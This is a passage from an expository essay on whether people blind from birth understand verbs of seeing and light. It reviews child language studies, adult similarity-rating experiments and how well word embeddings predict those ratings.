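These differences are connected to the verbs' meanings. People perceive events as well as objects, so verbs of perception can go with a whole clause, such as "what Barbara brought". Giving involves a giver, a gift and a recipient, so "give" needs three noun phrases. Looking is an action directed at a target, and seeing is the result. Gleitman reports that Kelli also understood this difference.

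In the mother's speech, "look" and "see" were the only common verbs that took clauses. According to Landau and Gleitman, frames and nearness together distinguished all the common verbs in the recordings from one another. A verb that takes clauses is probably about perceiving or thinking, and if the mother also uses it in simple sentences about things within reach, it is probably about perceiving with the hands. This is how they think Kelli arrived at her meaning. The recordings show that this information was available to her, but not that she used it.

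Gleitman argued in 1990 that sighted children face much the same problem. Whenever hounds chase a fox, the fox flees from the hounds, so watching the scene won't reveal which verb a speaker has used. A child can work it out from the sentence, because the subject of "flee" is the one running away. Nobody can see thinking at all. Parents also don't always describe what is happening. A mother says "Eat your peas!" when the child isn't eating them, and in one large set of recordings, 30 of the 80 sentences with "open" were not about anything going on at the time. Gleitman compared syntax to a zoom lens because it narrows the many possible interpretations of a scene to the one the speaker has in mind. She called learning verbs this way syntactic bootstrapping.

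The psychologist Steven Pinker had proposed the opposite order, in which children learn what a verb means by observation and then work out its frames from the meaning. Children's mistakes support him. One child told her mother "Don't eat the baby", meaning "don't feed her", apparently because she assumed that "eat" could mean "make someone eat", just as "sink" can mean "make something sink". By 2018 Gleitman thought that both processes occur and that observation comes first. Children learn some simple nouns, such as "spoon" and "doggy", by noticing what people are talking about, then use them to work out the grammar that later helps with harder words.

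A distributional model can learn sentence frames from text because they are patterns in which words occur together. For example, word2vec trained with a narrow window will pick up that "at" often follows "look". But the child in Gleitman's account also has an expectation about what sort of meaning goes with a clause, and she already connects some nouns to things. This resembles Harnad's requirement that a few words have a direct connection to the senses.

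Frames are also too coarse to give the full meaning of most visual verbs, since "glance", "peek" and "stare" all go with "at". Some of Gleitman's colleagues asked why she didn't let the child use everything else in the sentence too. Someone who knows that shrimp have veins can guess what "Devein that shrimp!" means, which they couldn't do from its frame alone. She agreed that a complete account had to include this kind of inference, and had left it out to see how far a very restricted learner could get. Frames don't explain how Kelli knew that her body would block her mother's view either. She may have learned that from years of showing things to someone who could see.

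### Blind toddlers' first words

Kelli's case shows what a blind child can learn, but not how typical she was. Landau and Gleitman found a mild early delay in the speech of their three blind children and nothing unusual after that. Larger samples show more early delay. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, collected vocabulary checklists from the parents of 40 blind children aged 7 to 57 months, none of whom had another diagnosed developmental condition. They compared each child with 6,574 sighted children. A 30-month-old blind child who said 300 words, for example, matched a typical 25-month-old sighted child and so counted as five months behind.

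The blind children's average delay was 7.2 months, but individual children ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind. About a fifth were ahead of the typical sighted child. The delay grew by about two weeks for each month of age, though this may partly be because a one-year-old has had little time to fall far behind.

Campbell and her co-authors matched blind and sighted children on how many words they said. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of nouns and verbs or in the topics of their words, and words that sighted adults rate as mainly visual dominated both vocabularies. However, most of these words name things that children can also perceive in other ways, such as a playground, which a blind child can climb on. Blind children were less likely than sighted children to say words for things that people can perceive only by sight.

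Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, matched 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies, and compared them on ten visual words: "look", "see", "dark" and seven colours. The odds of saying these words were 7.08 times as high for the sighted children, which doesn't mean that they said seven times as many of them. The groups did not differ on ten words for sounds or ten abstract words such as "think" and "tomorrow".

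A gap this large means that seeing helps children learn these words, at least at the start. Blind children can still learn them, since some were saying colour words at 16 months. Campbell and colleagues suggest that blind children may put off words they have little use for. They also consider whether parents fill in the checklist assuming that a blind child couldn't be saying "blue", but earlier comparisons of the checklist with recorded speech make a large bias unlikely. The checklist records which words a child says, not what the child understands by them. Kelli's behaviour with the table and the pocket is better evidence of understanding, though it comes from one child.

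Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, tested whether blind children learn visual words late because their parents avoid them. Fifteen blind and 15 sighted children, aged from six months to about two and a half years, wore an audio recorder for up to 16 hours, and the researchers transcribed 40 minutes per child. Highly visual words such as "see", "sky" and "moon" made up about 10% of the words they classified in the blind children's recordings and 11% in the sighted children's. The two groups heard about the same amount of speech and took part in similar numbers of conversational exchanges.

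The only significant difference was that 34% of the verbs blind children heard concerned past, future or hypothetical events, compared with 29% for sighted children. Campbell and colleagues guess that parents may not think to mention what a blind child can hear or feel. On a train, a parent might talk about the view with a sighted child, but with a blind child might talk about plans for the afternoon rather than the rumble of the wheels or the velvety seats. With only 30 children, the study could rule out large differences between the groups but not small or moderate ones.

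If the similarity holds up, blind children hear visual words about as often as sighted children do, and from people who can see, but they can't check those words against the scene. Language is therefore a likely source of what they eventually know about sight, and how much their parents talk to them is a less likely explanation for the early delay.

### Asking adults what the words mean

The blind preschoolers were still unclear about colour words in particular, so finding out where this learning ends requires evidence from adults. Landau and Gleitman asked an adult who had been blind from birth to define twenty verbs to do with seeing. Bedny and colleagues quote her definition of "notice" as seeing something that comes into view, but also perceiving and understanding it. She added that a person could sit in a rocking chair without noticing its colour. This example distinguishes having something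 in front of one's eyes from paying attention to it, and it doesn't sound like a memorised dictionary entry.

In a more systematic study in 2013, the linguist Alessandro Lenci and colleagues asked blind and sighted Italians to list features of five verbs of seeing, which translate roughly as "spot", "glimpse", "peep", "catch sight of" and "peer at". The features listed for "peep" included watching something, doing it secretly and not being seen. Both groups associated "spot" with seeing something far away. The blind speakers knew distinctions of a kind that sentence frames don't supply.

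Such answers are hard to turn into a measure of how closely the groups agree. As with definitions, people leave out what seems obvious to them, and they also express the same idea in different words. The answers for "spot" include both "far away" and "distance", which could be counted as one feature or two. If blind speakers preferred one wording and sighted speakers the other, counting them separately would make a difference in phrasing look like a difference in meaning, but grouping answers too loosely could hide a real difference. Bedny and colleagues therefore collected similarity ratings from blind and sighted adults instead.

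## Rating 2,041 verb pairs: blind and sighted adults compared

Bedny and colleagues recruited 25 adults who were blind from birth and 22 sighted adults, all of whom had learned English before the age of five. Problems with the eyes or optic nerve had caused the blindness, not brain damage, which might also have affected language. Sixteen of the blind participants had no light perception, and nine had minimal light perception.

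The researchers took frequent verbs from a standard classification by the linguist Beth Levin, and their list includes nearly all the common English verbs for seeing and for giving off light. The verbs fall into seven classes:

| Class | Examples | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | peek, stare, glimpse | 14 |
| Touching | stroke, pinch, prod | 15 |
| Finding out, by no particular sense ("amodal") | notice, investigate, learn | 15 |
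| Giving off light | sparkle, glow, blaze | 15 |
| Sounds of people and animals | growl, whisper, bark | 15 |
| Sounds of objects | clang, sizzle, beep | 15 |
| Ways of moving | hobble, roll, twirl | 15 |

The first class also had 15 verbs until the researchers dropped "ogle", which most participants in both groups found unfamiliar.

Verbs of seeing, touching and finding out formed one family, verbs of light and sound a second, and verbs of motion a third. Participants rated every possible pair within a family, so they compared "see" with "touch" and "buzz" with "sparkle", but never "peek" with "sparkle". Pairs with almost nothing in common would have needed only coarse judgments. The three families contain 946, 990 and 105 pairs, for a total of 2,041. Bedny and her co-authors also give 2,041 as the total before they dropped "ogle" and 15 mental verbs such as "enjoy", so each person probably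 rated somewhat more pairs.

Participants rated each pair from 1 to 7. They worked from home for a total of six to eight hours over two to four weeks. Blind participants listened to the verbs with screen readers, and sighted participants read them. Everyone first practised on 100 pairs of animals. The researchers told participants to judge meaning, not sound or spelling, and that there were no correct answers. To check attention, a tenth of the items used vegetable names written as verbs, such as "to carrot – to potato", and participants were supposed to type V for these instead of a number.

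To estimate the human ceiling for these verbs, the researchers collected a third set of ratings from sighted Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 37 of the 303 participants for giving the same answer throughout or finishing in under four minutes. The remaining 266 rated 100 to 200 pairs each, with 20 people rating each pair. The ceiling is the agreement between this reference group and the 22 sighted participants. If blindness changes what visual verbs mean to people, the blind participants should agree with the reference group less than the sighted participants do.

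### Agreement with the reference group

Some people use the whole of a seven-point scale and others stay between 3 and 5, so Bedny and colleagues first standardized each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their spread. They then averaged the ratings within each group and calculated rho between the group's matrix and the reference group's. They also calculated rho between each individual and the reference group, since a group's average can correlate highly with the reference group even if many of its members' ratings don't.

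| Agreement with the reference group | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of seeing, group average | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Verbs of seeing, typical individual | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Light verbs, group average | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Light verbs, typical individual | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The figures for individuals are lower, as expected without averaging. The paper reports them as Fisher's z, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which makes correlations easier to average. The table shows them converted back to r. On these individual figures, the difference between blind and sighted people was not close to statistically significant for either seeing (p = 0.4) or light (p = 0.8). For verbs of seeing, the blind group is slightly behind on the group average and slightly ahead on individuals, as one would expect if the two groups didn't really differ.

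The blind and sighted participants also agreed closely with each other. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) re-analysed the ratings in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* and found a correlation (rho) of 0.90 between the two groups for light verbs.

Both blind and sighted raters agree less on some classes of verbs than on others. *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (Bao and Hasson, 2024) reports that, for verbs of motion, agreement with the reference group was 0.75 for sighted participants and 0.72 for blind participants. A model that scored 0.7 on these verbs would therefore do about as well as people, while the same score on verbs about light would leave a lot of room for improvement.

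Verbs of finding out, such as "learn", don't obviously depend on sight, so they make a useful comparison. If blindness affected visual verbs in particular, blind participants should have been further behind on verbs of seeing than on verbs of finding out. The difference was slightly in the opposite direction but not significant (p = 0.08).

### Agreement within each group

If half of the blind participants had known what the verbs meant and the other half had guessed, their average ratings would still have looked roughly like those of the sighted participants. Earlier studies of colour words had found a similar mixture, with some blind adults judging colours as sighted people do and others giving idiosyncratic answers. Bedny and colleagues therefore measured in two ways how much the members of each group agreed with one another.

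The first measure, Kendall's W, starts with each rater's ranking of the verb pairs from least to most similar. For each pair, one adds up its ranks across all the raters. If the raters agree, some pairs get very high totals and others very low ones. If they disagree at random, the totals come out nearly equal. The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of pairs, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each pair's total and the average total. Suppose three people rank three pairs. If they all choose the order 1, 2, 3, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and W is 216/216 = 1. If their orders are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, every total is 6, and W is 0.

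For verbs of seeing, W was 0.31 in the sighted group and 0.33 in the blind group. For verbs about light, it was 0.38 in the sighted group and 0.39 in the blind group. These values are low because they compare individual people.

W is a single number for each group, so it doesn't show whether a difference between two groups is larger than chance would produce. To test this, the researchers correlated each participant's ratings with the average ratings of everyone else in the same group. This leave-one-out analysis gives one number per person, so a t-test can compare the groups. The groups did not differ significantly for verbs of seeing (p = 0.2) or light verbs (p = 0.63). Blind participants did not seem to be guessing more than sighted ones.

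### What the verbs look like on a map

Agreement could be high even if people made few distinctions, for example if everyone knew that "look" and "view" are close and had no opinion about the rest. To see which distinctions people were making, Bedny and colleagues summarised the similarity matrix with two methods.

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map. It can redraw the map of a country from the distances between its cities, and it can map verbs the same way if dissimilar verbs are treated as far apart. A program moves the points around until the distances on the map fit the ratings as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called stress.

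Here is an example with invented distances. Suppose that "blaze" is 3 away from "flash" and 3 away from "glow", that "twinkle" is also 3 away from each of those two, and that the remaining pairs, blaze–twinkle and flash–glow, are 4.2 apart. No arrangement of the four verbs along a line fits these distances. On a sheet of paper they fit almost perfectly, as the corners of a square with sides of 3. One direction across the square separates "blaze" and "flash" from "glow" and "twinkle", and the other separates "blaze" and "glow" from "flash" and "twinkle". Someone who knows English can then put names to the directions:

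| | Steady | On and off |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | blaze | flash |
| Faint | glow | twinkle |

The real ratings produced roughly this pattern for both groups. The two main dimensions for light verbs were intensity and periodicity (whether the light is steady or comes and goes), which linguists had identified in 1999 as central to the meanings of these verbs. Stress was low and almost the same for the sighted participants (0.08) and the blind ones (0.07). The linguists hadn't covered "blink", possibly because it also means briefly shutting one's eyes, so the researchers left it out of this map.

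For verbs of seeing, scaling fit well but gave no interpretable dimensions, so the researchers relied on the second method, hierarchical clustering. It starts with each verb in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union is least spread out, until only one is left. The order of the merges forms a tree. In both groups, the tree had three main branches: long or intense looking ("stare", "gawk", "leer"), brief looking ("peek", "glance", "glimpse"), and general verbs such as "look", "see" and "view".

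When the researchers mapped whole families of verbs, verbs of seeing, touching and finding out formed separate groups, and verbs of seeing were closer to those of finding out than to those of touching. This was true for blind participants too, although they might have been expected to put "look" near "feel", since Kelli at three took "look" to mean exploring with her hands when the instruction was for her. But the survey didn't say who was looking. Bedny and her co-authors conclude that, unless something suggests otherwise, blind speakers too take a verb of seeing to be about a sighted person.

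The paper doesn't test how blind people learn such distinctions, but it suggests some possibilities. If someone complains of being stared at all through lunch, a listener can work out that staring can last as long as lunch. A blind person who hears a sighted friend remark on a glowing star can infer that seeing works at a great distance, and that glowing makes no sound, because she hears nothing herself. The listener needs to know how long lunch lasts and that stars are far away, but she doesn't need to have seen anything.

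Like the ratings, the maps can't rule out a swap of bright and dim, because flipping or rotating a map doesn't change its distances. For touch verbs and for the sounds of objects, the researchers had to reorient one dimension of the sighted group's map to show it beside the blind group's.

### Touch and sound verbs

The researchers did find one difference between the groups, in verbs they had included mainly for comparison. On touch and sound verbs, blind participants agreed with each other more than sighted participants did. In the leave-one-out analysis, the typical correlation between a person and the rest of their group was:

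| | Sighted | Blind | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Sounds of people and animals | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Sounds of objects | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The two groups organised these verbs in much the same way. Both, for example, separated touching with the whole hand ("stroke", "rub") from touching with the fingertips ("pinch", "prod"). The blind participants were more consistent. On these verbs they agreed slightly better with the sighted reference group than the sighted participants did, though the difference was only marginally significant.

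Bedny and colleagues doubt that a better sense of touch and hearing gives blind people more precise meanings for the verbs. Blind people do better only on some tests, such as recognising patterns that resemble Braille, and sighted people are better at judging how high up a sound is coming from. If having no sight at all doesn't make the meanings of visual verbs less consistent, a small improvement in touch is unlikely to make the meanings of touch verbs more consistent.

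Bedny and her co-authors speculate that people agree more about words that are useful to them. Blind people may be more likely to ask to hold something or to describe what an event sounded like, and so may use verbs of touch and sound more often. They would not agree less about verbs of seeing, because they live among a sighted majority and hear these verbs constantly. The researchers suggest testing the hypothesis by counting touch and sound verbs in blind people's everyday speech and writing.

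An earlier experiment is relevant to this idea, though it counted sensory words of every kind, not just verbs. In *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*, Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues (2012) asked 30 French adults to describe their parents, and then to describe a toothbrush, a mobile phone, a bunch of keys and a wallet while handling them. Ten had been blind from birth, ten had become blind later, and ten were sighted people wearing blindfolds. When describing their parents, those blind from birth mentioned sounds more often than the other groups did, and mentioned visual things as often as sighted people did. All three groups seldom mentioned touch when describing their parents, and they mentioned it about equally often when describing the objects. These results fit the hypothesis for sound but not for touch. However, each group had only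 ten people, and touch rarely comes up when people describe their parents, so the study doesn't refute the hypothesis for touch.

The difference may not be reliable. A common correction for the three tests the researchers ran would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the result for the sounds of objects meets that threshold. The advantage on touch verbs was significantly larger than on verbs of finding out, but the advantage on sound verbs was not significantly larger than on verbs of motion.

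Bedny's laboratory later collected similar ratings and got a different result. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2025), 21 blind and 22 sighted adults rated pairs of words from 1 to 4 while lying in a brain scanner. Everyone listened to the words and wore a blindfold. The verbs described light, sounds, and actions of the hand and mouth. The blind participants agreed with each other less than the sighted ones did (correlations of 0.33 and 0.50, p = 0.02), and the size of this gap did not differ significantly between kinds of verb.

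The two studies differ in several ways. The scanner is less comfortable than one's own home, a four-point scale is coarser, and "pluck" and "pummel" are not quite verbs of touch perception. But it is hard to see why these differences would affect only blind people. The greater consistency of blind speakers on touch and sound verbs therefore needs another replication before anyone tries to explain it. The same result also weakens the earlier finding that blind speakers are as consistent as sighted ones on visual verbs.

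Agreement between the two groups fell less. The correlation between blind and sighted average ratings was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.90) for light verbs and 0.88 for the other verbs together.

### No difference found, and how large a difference could remain

Bedny and colleagues call the two groups' judgments of visual verbs indistinguishable because t-tests found no significant differences between them. But a p-value of 0.4 doesn't show that there is no difference. It means that a gap as large as the observed one would be unsurprising if the groups were the same, and a small study could also produce such a p-value when the groups really differ.

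An equivalence test would address the question more directly. The researcher decides beforehand what size of difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything bigger. The paper does not include this test, but its published averages and spreads are enough to roughly calculate which differences the data allow. For verbs of seeing, the typical sighted individual's correlation with the reference group was 0.47, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups puts the typical blind individual's correlation between about 0.44 and 0.56. For light verbs, the sighted figure was 0.59, and the blind figure could be between about 0.54 and 0.66.

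Blind speakers could therefore agree with sighted people slightly less than sighted people agree with each other, by perhaps 0.03 for verbs of seeing and 0.05 for verbs of light, or they could agree more. The data are hard to reconcile with the British empiricists' conclusion that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts, or with the old idea that visual words are meaningless to blind people.

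A calculation like this measures agreement averaged over the whole class of verbs. If blind speakers misunderstood only how "leer" differs from "gawk", that might change one pair in 91, and rho would hardly move.

Similarity ratings might also be too insensitive to detect an effect of blindness. Bedny and her co-authors argue that the touch and sound results show the task is sensitive enough, but those results now look shaky. Better evidence comes from the nouns that Hauptman and colleagues included. Blind and sighted ratings correlated at 0.70 for pairs of animals and at 0.86 for pairs of places, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. People learn what animals look like partly by seeing them, and the two groups' ratings of animals did differ. With the same method and participants, the groups agreed much more closely on light verbs.

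### Who took part

The blind participants were unusually well educated. Their most common qualification was a master's degree, compared with a bachelor's degree among the sighted participants, and ten of the 25 had a master's, doctoral or professional degree. Bedny and colleagues describe the groups as matched on education, but the match is only rough. Twenty of the 25 blind participants were women, compared with 11 of the 22 sighted ones. There is no obvious reason for sex to affect ratings of verbs like "glimmer", but more education probably means more reading and a larger vocabulary. People willing to spend six to eight hours rating verbs are probably also more interested in words than most.

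Blind people may have an advantage with language regardless of education. Occelli, Lacey and colleagues (2016) report in *Superior verbal abilities in congenital blindness* that many studies have found better verbal memory in people blind from birth than in sighted people. If blind speakers remember more of what they hear, language might make up for what they can't learn by looking. The result would still stand, since most researchers think this learning happens through language, but equal performance wouldn't show that sight contributes nothing. Sight might make these verbs easier to learn, and the blind participants might have reached the same level with more effort.

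The make-up of the sample matters most for claims about blind people in general. Blind or sighted adults with less education might do worse. But one blind person who has learned these verbs, whatever their education, is enough to disprove the claim that nobody can learn them without sight.

### Verbs without a scene

Participants rated single verbs. Bedny and colleagues point out that blind and sighted people may be most likely to agree on single words, because a single word's meaning has to be general. They give the example "Abigail glanced at Leo's face across the room." To judge whether Abigail now knows the colour of Leo's eyes, his mood, or whether he was wearing a hat, a reader has to know that a glance is short and also what people can make out from across a room in that time.

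*Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing* describes an experiment with 18 blind and 18 sighted people. They heard about someone looking at or listening to another person, from nearby or far away, briefly or for longer, and rated how likely the observer was to know things such as the other person's age or eye colour. Both groups thought that observers would learn more from close up and with more time, and they agreed on which features were easiest to make out, such as hair colour before eye colour. So blind people know the main principles of what sight can do, but their detailed judgments about seeing varied more from person to person than sighted participants' did, unlike in the 2019 verb ratings.

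People who understand verbs equally well can also use them differently. In the 2019 ratings, blind people agreed with the reference group on verbs of motion as well as sighted people did. In *Lack of visual experience affects multimodal language production* (Mamus, Speed and colleagues, 2023), blind, sighted and blindfolded people listened to the sounds of someone moving and described what happened. Compared with sighted people, blind people talked more about the path and less about the manner of movement, and mentioned more landmarks. A blind speaker may know exactly how "hobble" differs from "saunter" and still prefer to mention where the person was going. Ratings of verb pairs don't measure this difference, because the experimenter chooses the words.

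### Could equal ratings hide different meanings?

Bedny and colleagues don't claim that ratings give direct access to meaning. How similar two things seem depends on the context and purpose of the comparison. Grey is more like white than black when people describe hair, but more like black than white when they describe clouds. Students who rate foods for similarity put milk with ice cream because both are dairy products, though they know that milk also goes with bagels at breakfast. Ratings therefore capture only the kinds of similarity that the raters had in mind.

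This makes accidental agreement less likely. Blind participants had to know how the verbs differed and pick the same differences as sighted participants without being told which to consider. Bedny and her co-authors conclude that the two groups share both this knowledge and an understanding of how to interpret a question about verb similarity. But the groups might still differ on things that neither thought relevant. Bao and Hasson similarly point out that blind and sighted people could describe words quite differently and still rate their similarity the same way, if the features on which they differ have little effect on the ratings. They argue from the same data that this happens with some of the verbs.

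Blind and sighted people could also give the same rating by drawing on different kinds of knowledge. A sighted person might compare "peek" with "stare" by picturing them, while a blind person might remember what people say about peeking and staring, or think of feeling an object briefly or at length. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, argue that explicit judgments can't distinguish between these possibilities, and tried to do so indirectly. They asked 25 Italian adults who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 25 sighted adults, to memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar" with their hands either resting on the table or behind their backs. Earlier work had shown that people remember phrases about manual actions less well with their hands behind their backs, perhaps because the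 posture interferes with imagining the action.

The new experiment found the same effect in both groups for phrases about actions. For phrases about seeing, posture made a significant difference only to blind people. This suggests that for blind people "see" has some connection with the hands, as it did for Kelli. However, Dutriaux and Bottini expected blind people to remember "to see a guitar" less well with their hands behind their backs, but they remembered it better. This result is weak support for the theory behind the prediction, but it is still a difference between the groups that similarity ratings had not shown.

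Bedny and colleagues also consider whether blind participants did not really understand the verbs and relied only on which words they had heard together. They reject this for several reasons. Similarity ratings generally correlate with performance on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird. Blind people use visual words sensibly when they talk and define them well. Blind and sighted people also use the same brain regions when they reason about sentences with verbs of seeing.

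The first reason is weak because a connection found across people and words in general doesn't show what the blind participants relied on here. The definitions are stronger evidence. A woman who says that one can sit in a rocking chair without noticing its colour is applying "notice" to a situation she chose herself, and it is hard to see how she could do this just by remembering which words go together. But her definition doesn't show how she would have rated "notice" against "perceive", and someone who understands a verb might still rely on word patterns when giving quick ratings for 2,041 pairs. Word embeddings, which contain only such patterns, do predict part of both groups' ratings.

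## Predicting the verb ratings from word embeddings

At the end of their 2019 paper, Bedny and colleagues suggested using computational models to find out which facts about vision are easiest to learn from text, then comparing them with what blind speakers know. Lewis and colleagues published a small version of this comparison for the verbs later that year. It takes up one paragraph of a letter that is mostly about another study, of what blind people know about animals' appearance.

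They took the 15 verbs for giving off light, because light is what blind people have the least direct access to. For each verb they looked up a vector in a ready-made set based on English Wikipedia. The method behind the set, fastText, extends word2vec. It learns a vector for every short run of letters as well as for whole words, and adds these up to get a word's vector. Lewis and her co-authors then calculated how close the vectors were for every pair of verbs, and correlated the results with the average ratings of each group:

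| Light verbs | Blind | Sighted | Sighted reference group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Without "blink" | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The letter reports only the correlations without "blink". Pairs with this verb fitted badly, presumably because people also blink their eyes. A word embedding has one vector per spelling, so it blends all the uses of a word, and Wikipedia probably uses "blink" more often for eyes and the band Blink-182 than for lights. The raters saw "to blink" among other verbs for light and sound, so its meaning was clear to them. Leaving it out is reasonable, and Bedny and colleagues had also left it off their map of the light verbs. But dropping this one verb raised the correlation for sighted speakers from 0.47 to 0.59, so small differences between correlations over so few words shouldn't be taken too seriously.

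FastText's use of letters could also make verbs look alike partly because of their spelling, which the experimenters had told the human raters to ignore. "Glimmer" and "shimmer" share the letters "immer", and six of the 15 verbs begin with "gl". But GloVe doesn't use spelling, and it did about as well on the same verbs, so spelling can't be the main reason for the result.

The human ceiling for light verbs is far higher, at 0.91 for sighted and 0.93 for blind participants. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation it accounts for. By that measure, the Wikipedia vectors account for 35% of the variation in the sighted participants' ranking of verb pairs and 40% in the blind participants' ranking. The blind and sighted rankings correlate at 0.90, so each accounts for 81% of the variation in the other.

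### Seven classes of verbs

Lewis and colleagues tested only one class of verbs. Bao and Hasson later ran the same test on all seven, using GloVe vectors of 300 numbers per word, trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news text. They mainly wanted to find out whether blind and sighted people use similar information to represent what verbs mean. They first modified the vectors to fit each group's ratings better, and they also report how well the unmodified vectors did. The table gives these figures, along with the ceiling for the three classes where the papers give its value.

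| Verbs | GloVe, blind | GloVe, sighted | Ceiling, blind | Ceiling, sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Giving off light | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Finding out | 0.43 | 0.48 | | |
| Ways of moving | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Sounds of people and animals | 0.25 | 0.32 | | |
| Touching | 0.13 | 0.14 | | |
| Sounds of objects | 0.10 | 0.16 | | |

GloVe got closest to the ceiling on verbs of seeing, with 0.69 against 0.84 for sighted participants. On verbs of motion it got about halfway to the ceiling. It's not clear that it captured anything about verbs of touch or the sounds of objects. All four correlations for these classes are below 0.19, and with 105 pairs, two unrelated rankings will correlate at least that strongly, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

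Bao and Hasson also calculated the figures one verb at a time, ranking only the 14 or so pairs that contain a given verb, then averaging over the verbs. The classes were in much the same order. The figures for touch were 0.16 for blind participants and 0.14 for sighted ones, and those for light dropped somewhat, to 0.56 and 0.42.

Verbs of finding out, such as "learn" and "investigate", came third, behind both visual classes. If text can't convey sensory meaning, they should have come first, because a model that learns from text would lose the most on sensory words. The best purely text-based vectors reached 0.36 on the SimVerb-3500 test, which covers verbs of all kinds. GloVe therefore did better on visual verbs than such vectors do on verbs in general, though the raters in that test followed different instructions.

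Text vectors predict ratings of visual verbs well and ratings of touch verbs badly, for both blind and sighted people. Blind people's ratings alone would fit the idea that the vectors predict only what people have to learn from language, since blind people have patted dogs, scraped plates and heard bells chime but have never seen anything glitter. Sighted people have seen things glitter, however, so the pattern seems to come from the verbs or the vectors, not from how either group learned the words.

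### Why touch verbs came out so badly

Noise in the ratings is not the explanation. For the sounds of objects, the typical sighted person's ratings correlated at only 0.37 with those of the rest of the group, the lowest figure for any class where the paper gives one. This implies that the ratings of two individuals would correlate at about 0.17. Averaging cancels much of that noise, and a standard formula estimates by how much. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at about

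nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 21 people and an r of 0.17, the reliability of the average ratings is 3.57/4.4, or about 0.81. The averages were therefore stable enough for a good model to predict, but GloVe reached only 0.16.

The vectors may also mix up different meanings of a word, as with "blink". The touch verbs include "stroke", "pet", "tap", "pinch", "grip" and "pat". In news reports, a stroke is usually an illness or part of a golf score, a pet is an animal, and a tap supplies water. The vocabulary also ignores capital letters, so the vector for "pat" includes uses of the name Pat. Among the verbs for sounds of objects, "boom" probably occurs mostly with house prices and "click" with websites. Most light verbs, such as "glisten", "shimmer" and "twinkle", don't have this problem. But ambiguity probably explains only some of the gap, because the verbs of seeing did well even though "spot",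 "scan", "watch" and "peer" all have common uses that have little to do with looking.

Bedny and colleagues measured how common each verb was in film subtitles, and verbs of seeing varied more in frequency than any other class. A verb of seeing one standard deviation above the class average was about 17 times as common as an average one, compared with about 3.5 times for light verbs. People split the verbs of seeing into general ones ("see", "look", "view") and brief or prolonged ones ("glimpse", "gawk"). The general verbs are very common, and most of the others are rare. Word vectors tend to put common words near other common words, so some of GloVe's success on seeing may come from separating common verbs from rare ones without capturing much about looking. This can't explain the result for light verbs, which varied the least in frequency.

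Touch verbs and sounds of objects were also harder to lay out on a map. When Bedny and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, the stress (the mismatch between map and ratings) was 0.08 or less for both visual classes. For touch it was 0.11 in the sighted group and 0.09 in the blind group, and for the sounds of objects 0.13 and 0.11. Higher stress can come from noisier ratings, or from raters taking more things into account than a simple map can show. Light verbs differ mainly in how bright and steady the light is, while touches can differ in pressure, speed, the part of the hand, the surface, and whether the person being touched likes it. A cosine weighs all 300 entries in the GloVe vectors equally, and GloVe was not trained to pick out the differences the raters cared about. The vectors may therefore contain more information about touch than the cosines show. Bao and Hasson got much better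 fits by keeping only a selected subset of the entries.

Writers may also say more about some things than others. English has an unusually large visual vocabulary. A novelist who writes that somebody "glanced" at a letter rather than "stared" at it tells the reader something about that person's interest in it. Bedny and her co-authors make a similar point when they compare visual verbs with colours. We can infer something about what a person knows from whether they are staring or peeking, but little from the fact that strawberries are red. The difference between "rub" and "scrape" probably matters less to a story, and readers can usually work it out from the objects involved.

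Text may reflect what makes a sound rather than what the sound is like. Bacon sizzles and snakes hiss, so "sizzle" and "hiss" appear near different words, but people might well rate the verbs as similar because the noises are alike. By contrast, lights that look alike tend to come from the same sources. For example, stars both glimmer and twinkle, and jewels both sparkle and glitter. A model that learns which verbs go with which objects would then do well on light verbs and badly on sound verbs, even if writers described light and sound equally often. Nobody seems to have tested this on these verbs. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a relevant result by the psychologists Max Louwerse and Louise Connell, who used word co-occurrences in a large English corpus to predict which sense a word belongs to. Their predictions worked, but only coarsely. Telling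 touch words from sound words is much easier than ordering 105 pairs of touch verbs, so the two results are compatible.

A fairly simple test could separate these explanations. If the problem is ambiguity, giving a model each verb in a sentence that settles its meaning, such as "she stroked the cat", should raise the figure for touch a lot. If the problem is what writers leave out, such sentences shouldn't help much.

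### Tracking words or understanding sentences

The 2019 paper and the letter disagree about what the blind participants were doing. Bedny and colleagues rejected the idea that these participants only remembered which words they had heard together. They cited the link between similarity ratings and other tasks, blind people's good definitions, and the brain regions that both blind and sighted people use when they reason about seeing.

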